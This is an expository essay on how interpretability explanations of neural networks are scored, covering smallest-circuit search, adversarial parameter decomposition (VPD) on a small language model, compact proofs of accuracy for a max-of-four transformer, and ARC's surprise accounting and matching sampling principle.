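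A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies whether people can explain single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models pass its tests, far more than in dense ones. It also treats zero weights as trivially interpretable, which is fair for each weight on its own. But in a model where 99.9% of weights are zero, nearly all the weights would count as explained before anyone had examined the network, so the share of non-zero weights explained is more informative.

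### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A network with 300 parts has 2^300 possible circuits, or about 10^90, so nobody can test them all. The search is hard because the effect of removing one part depends on which other parts remain. A large number of candidates alone wouldn't make it hard, since navigation software can find the shortest route across a city without checking each of the vast number of possible routes.

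Suppose one unit in a reward model adds 5 to every score and another subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the scores, but removing both does not. A search that removes one part at a time and puts it back if the output changes will keep both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which this kind of search misses a smaller circuit because two units cancel. The two word-counting units cause the opposite problem, since each seems unnecessary until the other is removed. A search guaranteed to find the smallest circuit has to consider combinations of parts, and the number of combinations doubles with every part added.

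Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for standard multilayer networks, and that many remain intractable even to approximate. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had earlier proved a related result about finding the smallest part of a neural circuit that can produce the same behaviour. That result doesn't transfer directly to transformers, because the circuits it covers can contain loops. Loops make it hard even to work out what a given circuit does, whereas a single pass through a transformer is easy to compute.

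These theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier, but there are signs of the difficulty in practice. Mueller and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each connection separately and built circuits from the most important ones. On the names task, these circuits scored a nearly perfect 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where a linear approximation that needs less compute scored 0.15. They suggest that the exact method may have done worse because it used fewer examples, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

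The pruning algorithm for weight-sparse transformers chooses all the nodes jointly and finds much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their individual effects, but it still leaves some nodes that a person can remove by hand. The size of a circuit it finds is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. The sixteenfold difference between sparse and dense models is a ratio of two such bounds, and would be an overestimate if the algorithm came closer to the minimum in sparse models than in dense ones.

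## How can a network's weights be split into simple parts?

The size of a circuit depends on which units a researcher counts, and neurons, attention heads or sparse autoencoder features may not match the network's own mechanisms. Parameter decomposition looks for the units in the weights. It writes the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

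Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and based it on the minimum description length principle. Describing a network neuron by neuron would be accurate but unnecessarily long. They prefer one component for each mechanism, such as the stored fact that the sky is blue, even if the weights that store it lie in several layers. Removing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact and not otherwise.

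### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for a decomposition:

- Parameter faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on any particular input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: on any input, the needed components produce the right output by themselves and also alongside any selection of the others.
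- Simplicity: each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Without the last requirement, someone could declare the whole network to be a single component, which would meet the other three.

Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter than a test that only removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once. In the earlier example, one unit adds 5 to every score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the scores unchanged, so the weaker test would accept that neither matters. Mechanistic faithfulness also covers removing just one of them, which changes the scores, so both count as needed.

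In recent versions of the method, the basic piece is a subcomponent, a rank-one part of a single weight matrix W:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent produces an output along u in proportion to how far the incoming activations point along v. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate more mechanisms than a layer has neurons.

### From attributions to random ablation

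Braun and colleagues' original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output on a given input. It kept the k components with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce the network's output. Another loss term kept each component's rank low. Rank isn't differentiable, so this term penalised a matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of its independent directions.

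The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors, but it was hard to use on larger ones. Every component was as big as the whole network, so a thousand components took a thousand times as much memory as the network. The researchers had to choose k in advance, and the results were very sensitive to it. Gradients can also give poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

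Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They switched to rank-one subcomponents, which need 1,536 numbers each for a 768 by 768 matrix, instead of 589,824. They replaced k and the gradients with small networks trained to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, on each input. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and compares the output with the original network's. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. A penalty pushes every g towards 0, so g should stay high only where ablation would damage the output.

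One of the toy networks computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods split its input weights into 100 pieces, one for each function. The attribution-based method also split the output weights into about 100 pieces, but the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were active together, which amounts to one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues say the earlier result came from a poor choice of k. If they are right, the output weights are a single mechanism that the attribution-based method split by mistake.

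### Adversarial ablation

Random ablation rarely tests the most damaging combination. When the researchers moved from toy networks to language models, they found that if a decomposition was trained only with random ablation, some combinations of supposedly harmless ablations could make the output worse than random.

Adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026, adds an optimiser that searches for these combinations. It adjusts the masks (the numbers that multiply the subcomponents) to push the output as far as possible from the original, while keeping each mask between g and 1. The decomposition then trains to withstand the result. The full loss is

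0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_random + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_remainder

The first two terms promote mechanistic faithfulness by measuring the KL divergence between the original output and the output under adversarial or random masks. L_importance promotes minimality by summing g^p over all subcomponents. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. L_frequency promotes simplicity. L_remainder is the mean squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD keeps this difference as an extra piece so that the total equals the original weights exactly, but treats the piece as unneeded on every input. The coefficients are a poor guide to which terms matter most, because the terms have very different scales.

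### Why rank one isn't simple enough

Rank-one matrices are the simplest matrices by rank, but one of them can still hold several mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism in a reward model detects apologies, another detects numbered lists, and both raise the score by writing along the same direction u. Their sum is

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which is also rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 small circuits in which groups of eight merge this way, so that eight rank-one matrices contain all 64. They also saw signs of the problem in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether the activations pointed along the read direction or against it.

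Separating such mechanisms does not lower the importance penalty. If 500 positions in a text need the apology mechanism and 500 others need the list mechanism, a merged subcomponent is used 1,000 times. Two separate subcomponents are used 500 times each, so the total is the same.

The frequency penalty breaks the tie by penalizing each use of a subcomponent more when the network uses it often. When g is always 0 or 1, a subcomponent used at s positions adds s log₂(1 + s) to the penalty, before averaging over positions. The merged subcomponent adds about 9,970 and the two separate ones add about 8,970 in total, so separating them lowers the penalty. Cutting a single mechanism into two arbitrary halves would raise the penalty to about 19,930, because the network would use both halves at all 1,000 positions.

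Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, but they also give an argument for it based on description length. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers causes a small error each time the network uses it. To keep the total error within a fixed limit, a subcomponent that is used more often needs more precise numbers, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses.

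However, the argument counts those bits every time a subcomponent is used, as if the sender had to transmit it again. A sender who transmitted the whole dictionary once would send those bits only once, and could then save bits by giving the most common subcomponents the shortest names. The penalty therefore suits a short explanation of each input separately, but is harder to justify for a short description of the whole network.

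### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, possibly in different matrices. To group them, Bushnaq and colleagues minimise

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions that need group i, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. The log₂ k bits name a group to someone who already has the dictionary. The term α rᵢ stands for the cost of describing the group's contents to someone who doesn't, and α sets how much that cost matters.

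Merging two subcomponents means naming one group instead of two when both are in use, but it also means describing both when only one is. For two equally common subcomponents, merging lowers the total if

α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2

where c is the chance that the network needs one of them, given that it needs the other. With 10,000 groups and α = 1, they should merge if c is above about 13%. With α = 10, c has to exceed 60%. The groups therefore depend heavily on α, which the researchers didn't tune carefully.

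The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, usually choosing one of the merges that give the shortest description. It uses the grouping reached when further merging stops shortening the description. It counts subcomponents as used together only when they are used at the same position in the text, so it can miss an attention mechanism whose parts act on different words. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analyses because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

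### A 67-million-parameter language model

VPD split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model into 38,912 subcomponents. The model has 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the tables that convert between tokens and activations. By the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were still live, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1%, at each position.

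Those 205 subcomponents contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, compared with the original 28 million weights. All the live subcomponents together contain 15 to 38 million numbers, so VPD gives a shorter description of what the model uses at one position, but not necessarily of the whole model.

The table shows how well the model predicts text under different masks when the remainder is left out. "Compute recovered" is the share of training the original model had completed when its loss matched the masked model's.

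| Mask | Cross-entropy loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every subcomponent multiplied by g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

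With only the supposedly needed subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. It does better with random masks because they leave the other subcomponents partly in place, so those subcomponents must collectively contribute something. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for GPT-4 when a sparse autoencoder replaces a single layer's activations, though they caution that the two models may have been trained with different compute efficiency.

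Adversarial masks do much more damage. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's output after different numbers of optimisation steps.

| Adversarial steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.26 | 40.22 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the optimiser has found ablations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that make the model far worse than uniform guessing.

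The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects than the manual edit did, even though they had picked a favourable case for the manual edit.

The model is tiny by current standards. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which builds on VPD, describes its decompositions of larger models as uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing.

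### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder replaces one of a network's MLP layers (the layers made of ordinary neurons) with a sparse dictionary. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also write to several later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of the language model with transcoders of both kinds, or with the VPD version of those layers, and measured how much the prediction loss rose.

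Transcoder features and VPD subcomponents are different kinds of object, so active parts were counted in three ways. The first count is the number of active features per transcoder or active subcomponents per weight matrix. The second is the number of active parts that contribute to each layer's output, which accounts for the two matrices in each VPD layer and the several layers that a cross-layer feature affects. The third is the total number of values in the active parts. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP layer contains 3,840 values, compared with 1,536 for a feature that reads and writes 768 activations. VPD had a lower loss at equal counts under all three methods.

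But the transcoders were trained to copy each layer's activations, including details that barely affect the model's predictions. VPD was trained to match the model's output, which is what the test measured, so the test favoured VPD. When the researchers trained transcoders to match the output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best single-layer transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 with 32 active features and by about 0.23 with 16, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

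Those transcoders were each trained on the original model's activations. When each instead read activations containing the errors of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with such errors did badly when they read the original activations, raising the loss by 1.6 to 2.2, because they had learnt to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the layers. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both tests and when the researchers replaced one layer at a time. This stability is better evidence of faithfulness than the first comparison, because a correct account of a layer should still work when the layers around it change.

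VPD also seems less prone to feature splitting than transcoders. With anywhere from half to four times the original number of subcomponents, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting those active at least once per million tokens. With transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

A second test is less convincing. It counted a feature as split if the feature had more than one match in a larger dictionary, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions. By this measure, 57% of features in a small transcoder were split, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in a small VPD run. But even VPD runs that differed only in their random seed had an average best similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for standard single-layer transcoders. VPD's split rate may therefore be low because many subcomponents had no match at all.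 The low similarity also means VPD doesn't reliably find the same parts twice. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

### A component for every data point

Counting active components can't detect a decomposition that memorises the data. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate low-rank component for every training data point. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own data point, where its causal importance is 1, and has an importance of 0 on all the others. One final component, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes the components sum to the original weights. Only one component is active on each training input, but the decomposition doesn't explain how the network works.

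For example, suppose a reward model gives 2 points for each correct fact and 1 for each source, so its weights are (2, 1). Answer A, with one fact and one source, scores 3, and answer B, with one fact and two sources, scores 4. A sensible decomposition has the components (2, 0) and (0, 1), and scoring either answer requires both. The lookup table could use (3, 0) for A, (4, 0) for B, and (−5, 1) so that the components still add up to (2, 1). Scoring each answer then requires only one component, so by this count the lookup table is simpler.

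Ablating the supposedly unneeded components in different combinations shows that they affect A's score. With only its own component, A gets the correct score of 3. Keeping B's component as well changes the score to 7, and keeping the balancing component instead of B's changes it to −1. The score is correct only when both are kept or both are removed. Including the size of the whole dictionary in the simplicity measure would also penalize a lookup table, as it did for sparse autoencoders, but the ablation test rejects this one even when its dictionary is small.

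The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains input A and another explains input B, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In principle, researchers could merge explanations of single inputs into an explanation of a whole behaviour, and eventually of the whole network.

In the language model, the number of subcomponents the researchers found for closing an angle bracket depended heavily on the test. When they required the right prediction only with everything else scaled down, they found a set of 14, which failed completely under adversarial masks. They found 162 when they searched with adversarial masks on a slightly shorter prompt. A post about the work, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, also reports that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which parts affected the output.

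### How much robustness to require

Requiring the output to stay nearly the same under every possible combination of ablations would rule out some good explanations too. Networks can hold more circuits than neurons, and the circuits that aren't in use on an input still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1. If an adversary removes only the circuits with negative contributions, the total rises to about 50. To pass the test, a decomposition would have to list thousands of idle circuits as needed, so a short description of only the circuits in use would fail.

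VPD therefore limits how much the adversary can adapt to individual inputs. In evaluation, the optimiser must use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch, so it has to exploit faults that affect many inputs. In training, its masks carry over from one batch to the next. Even with this limit, the divergence reached 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues think a substantially more robust decomposition is possible, and they don't know how much robustness is enough.

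They suggest deciding by the intended use. A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology might ablate the relevant subcomponents and would need the model to behave normally on other subjects. An ablation that causes trouble only when tuned to a particular sentence wouldn't matter much for that purpose. This is a reasonable standard for editing, but it makes the acceptable length of an explanation depend on how it will be used.

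VPD is designed to find a short description of the weights in use on an input, but Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation those weights perform. Two hundred subcomponents could still interact in complicated ways when their outputs are combined at a layer's neurons, and neither rank nor frequency of use would reveal this. The researchers call their penalties proxies and have no reason to think they are the best ones. They also acknowledge that they lack a principled, general-purpose measure of how computationally simple a subcomponent is.

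## Can an explanation be scored by the proof or prediction it supports?

Researchers can score an explanation by how well it supports a proof or prediction, rather than by counting its parts. Someone who understands why a network gives the right answers should be able to prove or predict its accuracy with less work than running it on every input.

### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations into proofs that a model is right on at least a certain percentage of inputs. Each proof combines a general mathematical argument with a computation on the model's weights. The argument shows that the number the computation returns can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound uselessly low, but not false.

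The researchers judge a proof by its tightness and its length. Tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy. Length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation, since anyone checking the proof has to go through them. Running the model on every input gives a perfectly tight bound and a very long proof. The statement "the accuracy is at least 0%" needs no computation but is useless. A good explanation should allow a proof that is both short and fairly tight.

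These proofs resemble a severe form of ablation, because the researchers must assume that the parts an explanation leaves out take the most damaging values possible.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model has one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. The models average 99.92% accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, although each saw less than 2.5% of them in training.

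The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer one smaller, then copies what it attends to into the output. For the sequence 20, 20, 20, 21, the single 21 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53% of the attention, so the output narrowly favours 21. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the attention head have little effect on the output.

The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the model on every sequence. The next proof, called the cubic proof, uses the fact that the attention head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than repeating the worst of them would. To show that the model is right on 9, 3, 50, 17, it's enough to check sequences with the same largest and last numbers whose other entries come from the original and include at most one value besides those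 two, such as 9, 9, 50, 17 and 3, 3, 50, 17. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values rather than the fourth power. The cubic proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, and its average bound is 95.3%.

Sub-cubic proofs save more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers as one case and using the worst case among them. They also bound different parts of the model separately, which can make the overall bound much weaker. Suppose the model's margin is f + g, and both parts depend on the same number y. When y = 0, f is 0 and g is about 10. When y = 1, f is 10 and g is about 0. The margin is always about 10, but adding the separate minimums gives about 0. If the researchers know that g depends almost entirely on y, they can add g's average for each y to f before taking the minimum, and get a bound close to 10. This method doubled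 the average bound of one sub-cubic proof, from 34.9% to 70.2%, while keeping the proof roughly the same length.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
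| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

In total, Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds.

The strategies also work on longer sequences. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The cubic proof gave an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes.

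### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table gives unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour in full, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof splits the model into five tables, three 64 by 64 and two 64 by 4, which leaves 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴.

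Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive and conclude that short proofs seem both to require and to provide understanding. Most of the correlation comes from the large gaps between brute force, the cubic proof and the rest. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, the one with simplified attention leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the basic version but takes more operations. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because a proof that treats part of the model as a large unexplained table has to compute and check its entries.

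Better evidence comes from comparing models while keeping the type of proof fixed. Some proofs assume that the attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to, which would make the table of scores rank one. The table is never exactly rank one, but it is closer in some models than in others. Models that fitted the assumption better had tighter bounds, but even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the fit explained only 41% of the variation.

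Across all the strategies, however, more understanding went with looser bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A proof that relies more on an explanation compresses the model further and loses some accuracy unless the explanation is perfect. Tightness is therefore a fair way to compare explanations only when the proofs are about equally long.

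### Errors that accumulate

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Replacing their product with a rank-one matrix causes only a small error. Approximating each of the four matrices separately takes less computation, but the researchers then had to assume that the four small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

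This gap between real and worst-case errors can grow quickly. For example, a 64 by 64 matrix of random +1s and −1s typically stretches a vector by a factor of 8. Someone who knows only the size of the entries has to allow for a factor of 64, because the signs might all line up. After four such matrices, the typical factor is 4,096 and the worst case is about 16.8 million.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across the layers of a network. If so, a good account of the mechanism could still lead to a useless proof. A loose bound might mean the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody can prove the leftover noise is harmless.

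### Proofs about group operations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks had one hidden layer and learnt to predict which of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects results from doing one rearrangement after another. One research team had explained such networks in terms of matrices that represent the rearrangements, and another in terms of cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that a neuron responds to in the same way. Wu and colleagues found additional structure that connects the two accounts, in which the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors.

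To turn an explanation into a proof, the researchers build an idealised network that follows it exactly. They calculate how far the correct answer's score leads the others in this network, and how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 points and no score differs by more than 2, the lead can shrink by at most 4, so the real network is also right. The bound is the share of inputs on which the lead is large enough. Under Wu and colleagues' explanation, the idealised network's lead is the same for every pair of rearrangements, so one run is enough to check it.

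Across 100 trained networks, brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, and the new proof took 0.75 seconds. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. The new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%, but most individual bounds were close to either 100% or 0%.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking neurons that the mechanism requires. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks without these departures. Excluding the other networks after seeing their bounds makes the explanation look better, but the researchers say they learned that their understanding of some networks was incomplete by trying and failing to prove good bounds.

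Ablation-style tests were less informative here. Such interventions had earlier seemed to support the coset explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they ran them on a network where they knew the explanation couldn't hold. They caution, however, that a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation. The coset account contains true observations about the neurons, and a more skilful proof might have made better use of them.

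### Proofs from learned features

Writing a new proof by hand for every model and task isn't practical for large networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe based on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct several layers at once from one shared set of features. The proof follows the reconstruction error through the network. If εₗ is the limit on the error at layer l, then

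εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the new error that arises when the features are carried from one layer to the next. If every K is 3 and every t is 0.1, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. A single feature's effect on a neuron is easy to calculate, but when several features affect the same neuron, its response to all of them together may differ from the sum of its responses to each. The researchers trained crosscoders on a language model with 33 million parameters and added a penalty on these interactions. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for an average of 30% of the total input from features. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with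 an increase in error of about 20%.

The penalty also made single features more useful. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The bounds for the whole model were still useless, although those for individual MLP layers were not. For now, the method is better for finding interactions than for proving accuracy.

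### The weights or the computation?

The cubic proof takes about 34 million operations, while finding the model's accuracy without an explanation takes about 140 trillion, because the model has to be run on every input. The proof does look excessive by the usual measure of description length, which is based on a network's weights, since this model has only about 8,300. But a list of those weights, though complete, doesn't show how accurate the model is.

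The argument for compact proofs is that an explanation should compress the trace of the computation, a record of every step the network takes on all the data. The trace is much longer than the list of weights, and shortening that list can even make the trace longer. A training program and a random seed may be the shortest description of a network, but anyone who starts from them has to repeat the training before checking a single answer. A trace also includes every use of a subcomponent, which lends some support to the frequency penalty in adversarial parameter decomposition.

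The length of a trace depends on the inputs and the property being proved. With only ten inputs, brute force already takes little work, so no explanation can save much. A proof about accuracy can ignore anything in the network that doesn't affect accuracy. Trace length can therefore be used to judge explanations of a particular behaviour, but it doesn't measure how simple the network is overall.

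### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that such proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using heuristic explanations instead, which assume that parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, rather than assuming the worst. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is the natural estimate if you know of no pattern in them. Unlike a proof, such an estimate may change when someone finds more structure. ARC's heuristic explanation of the largest-of-four model approximates the leftover errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds.

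ARC scores heuristic explanations by

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

measured in bits. The surprise of the explanation is the number of free choices it makes, or equivalently the number of coincidences it points out. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still is once someone accepts the explanation. They play the roles of proof length and tightness, but because both are in bits, they can be added.

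ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It has a top half and a bottom half, which read the same inputs, and a final gate that combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC improves the explanation in steps:

- Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUEs have a surprise of 256 bits.
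- The final gate is an OR. Noticing this takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.
- The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other lacks one, and in later layers the halves match. Stating this for 15 pairs of positions takes 15 bits. Corresponding signals in the two halves now tend to be opposites. If the AND and OR gates are random, this correlation halves at each layer, from −1 at the start to −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that the final gate outputs TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or about 0.781.
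- Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits for 7 pairs of gates. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Bits to explain | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
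| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total surprise by only 0.08 bits, yet the full explanation depends on it. ARC hopes to find explanations of neural networks by gradually adjusting the explanations' free parameters to lower the total surprise. Such a search could easily stop at 107 bits if it didn't consider both patterns together.

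### How this differs from description length

Surprise accounting looks like a two-part code, and ARC compares it to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that balances a statistical model's fit against its number of parameters. But a two-part code is for choosing a model of some data. The best model of the circuit's 256 outputs by that standard would be the rule "always TRUE", which takes very few bits and predicts every output but doesn't explain why this circuit behaves that way. In surprise accounting, the circuit is already known, and asserting its 256 outputs without a reason would take 256 bits.

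The explanation is also shorter than a description of the circuit. With the layout fixed, the circuit has 15 gates that could each be AND or OR, and 30 positions that might hold a NOT gate, so describing it takes 45 bits. The explanation takes 23 bits because it describes only how the bottom half relates to the top, so it works for any of the 2²² possible top halves.

The figure of 23 bits depends on the class of circuits the explainer has in mind, much as description length depends on the choice of language. ARC assumes that AND and OR are equally likely and that the layout is known. If each gate could have been any of four types, noticing the final OR would take 2 bits and noticing the seven pairs of gates would take 14, raising the total from 23 bits to 31. If the wiring of the bottom half were also random, noticing that the eight inputs appear in the same order would add log₂(8!), or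 about 15 bits. An engineer who often sees circuits built from a random half and its negation would need only 1 bit, to explain the final OR gate.

None of these classes is correct, and the choice is harder for a neural network. Almost everything useful about a trained network is surprising compared with networks with random weights, but very little may be surprising compared with other networks trained the same way. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, and says there is no reason to expect a better explanation if the two match. This comparison works for the circuit because ARC built it and knew which choices were random. For a trained network, someone would first have to measure how much training had selected for the behaviour.

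### The matching sampling principle

In practice, people estimate a model's accuracy by testing it on random inputs. Even Gross and colleagues did this for their longer sequences, where brute force was impossible. Sampling takes little compute and is accurate for common behaviour, but it doesn't explain the result and works badly for rare events.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates this with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, and an explanation shows they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three chances separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the full event would take about 10¹⁸.

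In 2025, ARC made beating sampling its main goal. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for every network, there is an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. Suppose sampling would use 1/ε² random inputs. The algorithm may take about as long as running the network on that many inputs, and its squared error must be at most

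ε² × the variance of the network's output

With ε = 0.01, the algorithm has as much time as about 10,000 runs take, and its squared error can be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance.

The estimate must also be mechanistic, meaning that it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose an explanation predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs tested. A sampling algorithm would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count those 100 outputs but keep the predicted average of 0 for all the other inputs until something in the network's structure justified changing it. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't fully precise.

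ARC noticed a loophole in its first version, which allowed an "explanation" to simply state the average output. The revised version splits each input into a context and a random remainder, and requires the average output for a randomly chosen context. An explanation can't easily list the average outputs for every context, because its length may be at most proportional to the number of weights.

That limit is the only simplicity requirement on the explanation. It can be as long and unreadable as the network, because only an algorithm needs to use it. ARC now measures an explanation mainly by how much it improves predictions for a given amount of computation. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, presents the principle as a possible way to formally define mechanistic interpretability.

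An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. In another version of the principle, an algorithm that produces the explanation runs alongside training and takes about as long. It records structure as training creates it, which might be much easier than recovering the structure from the finished weights.

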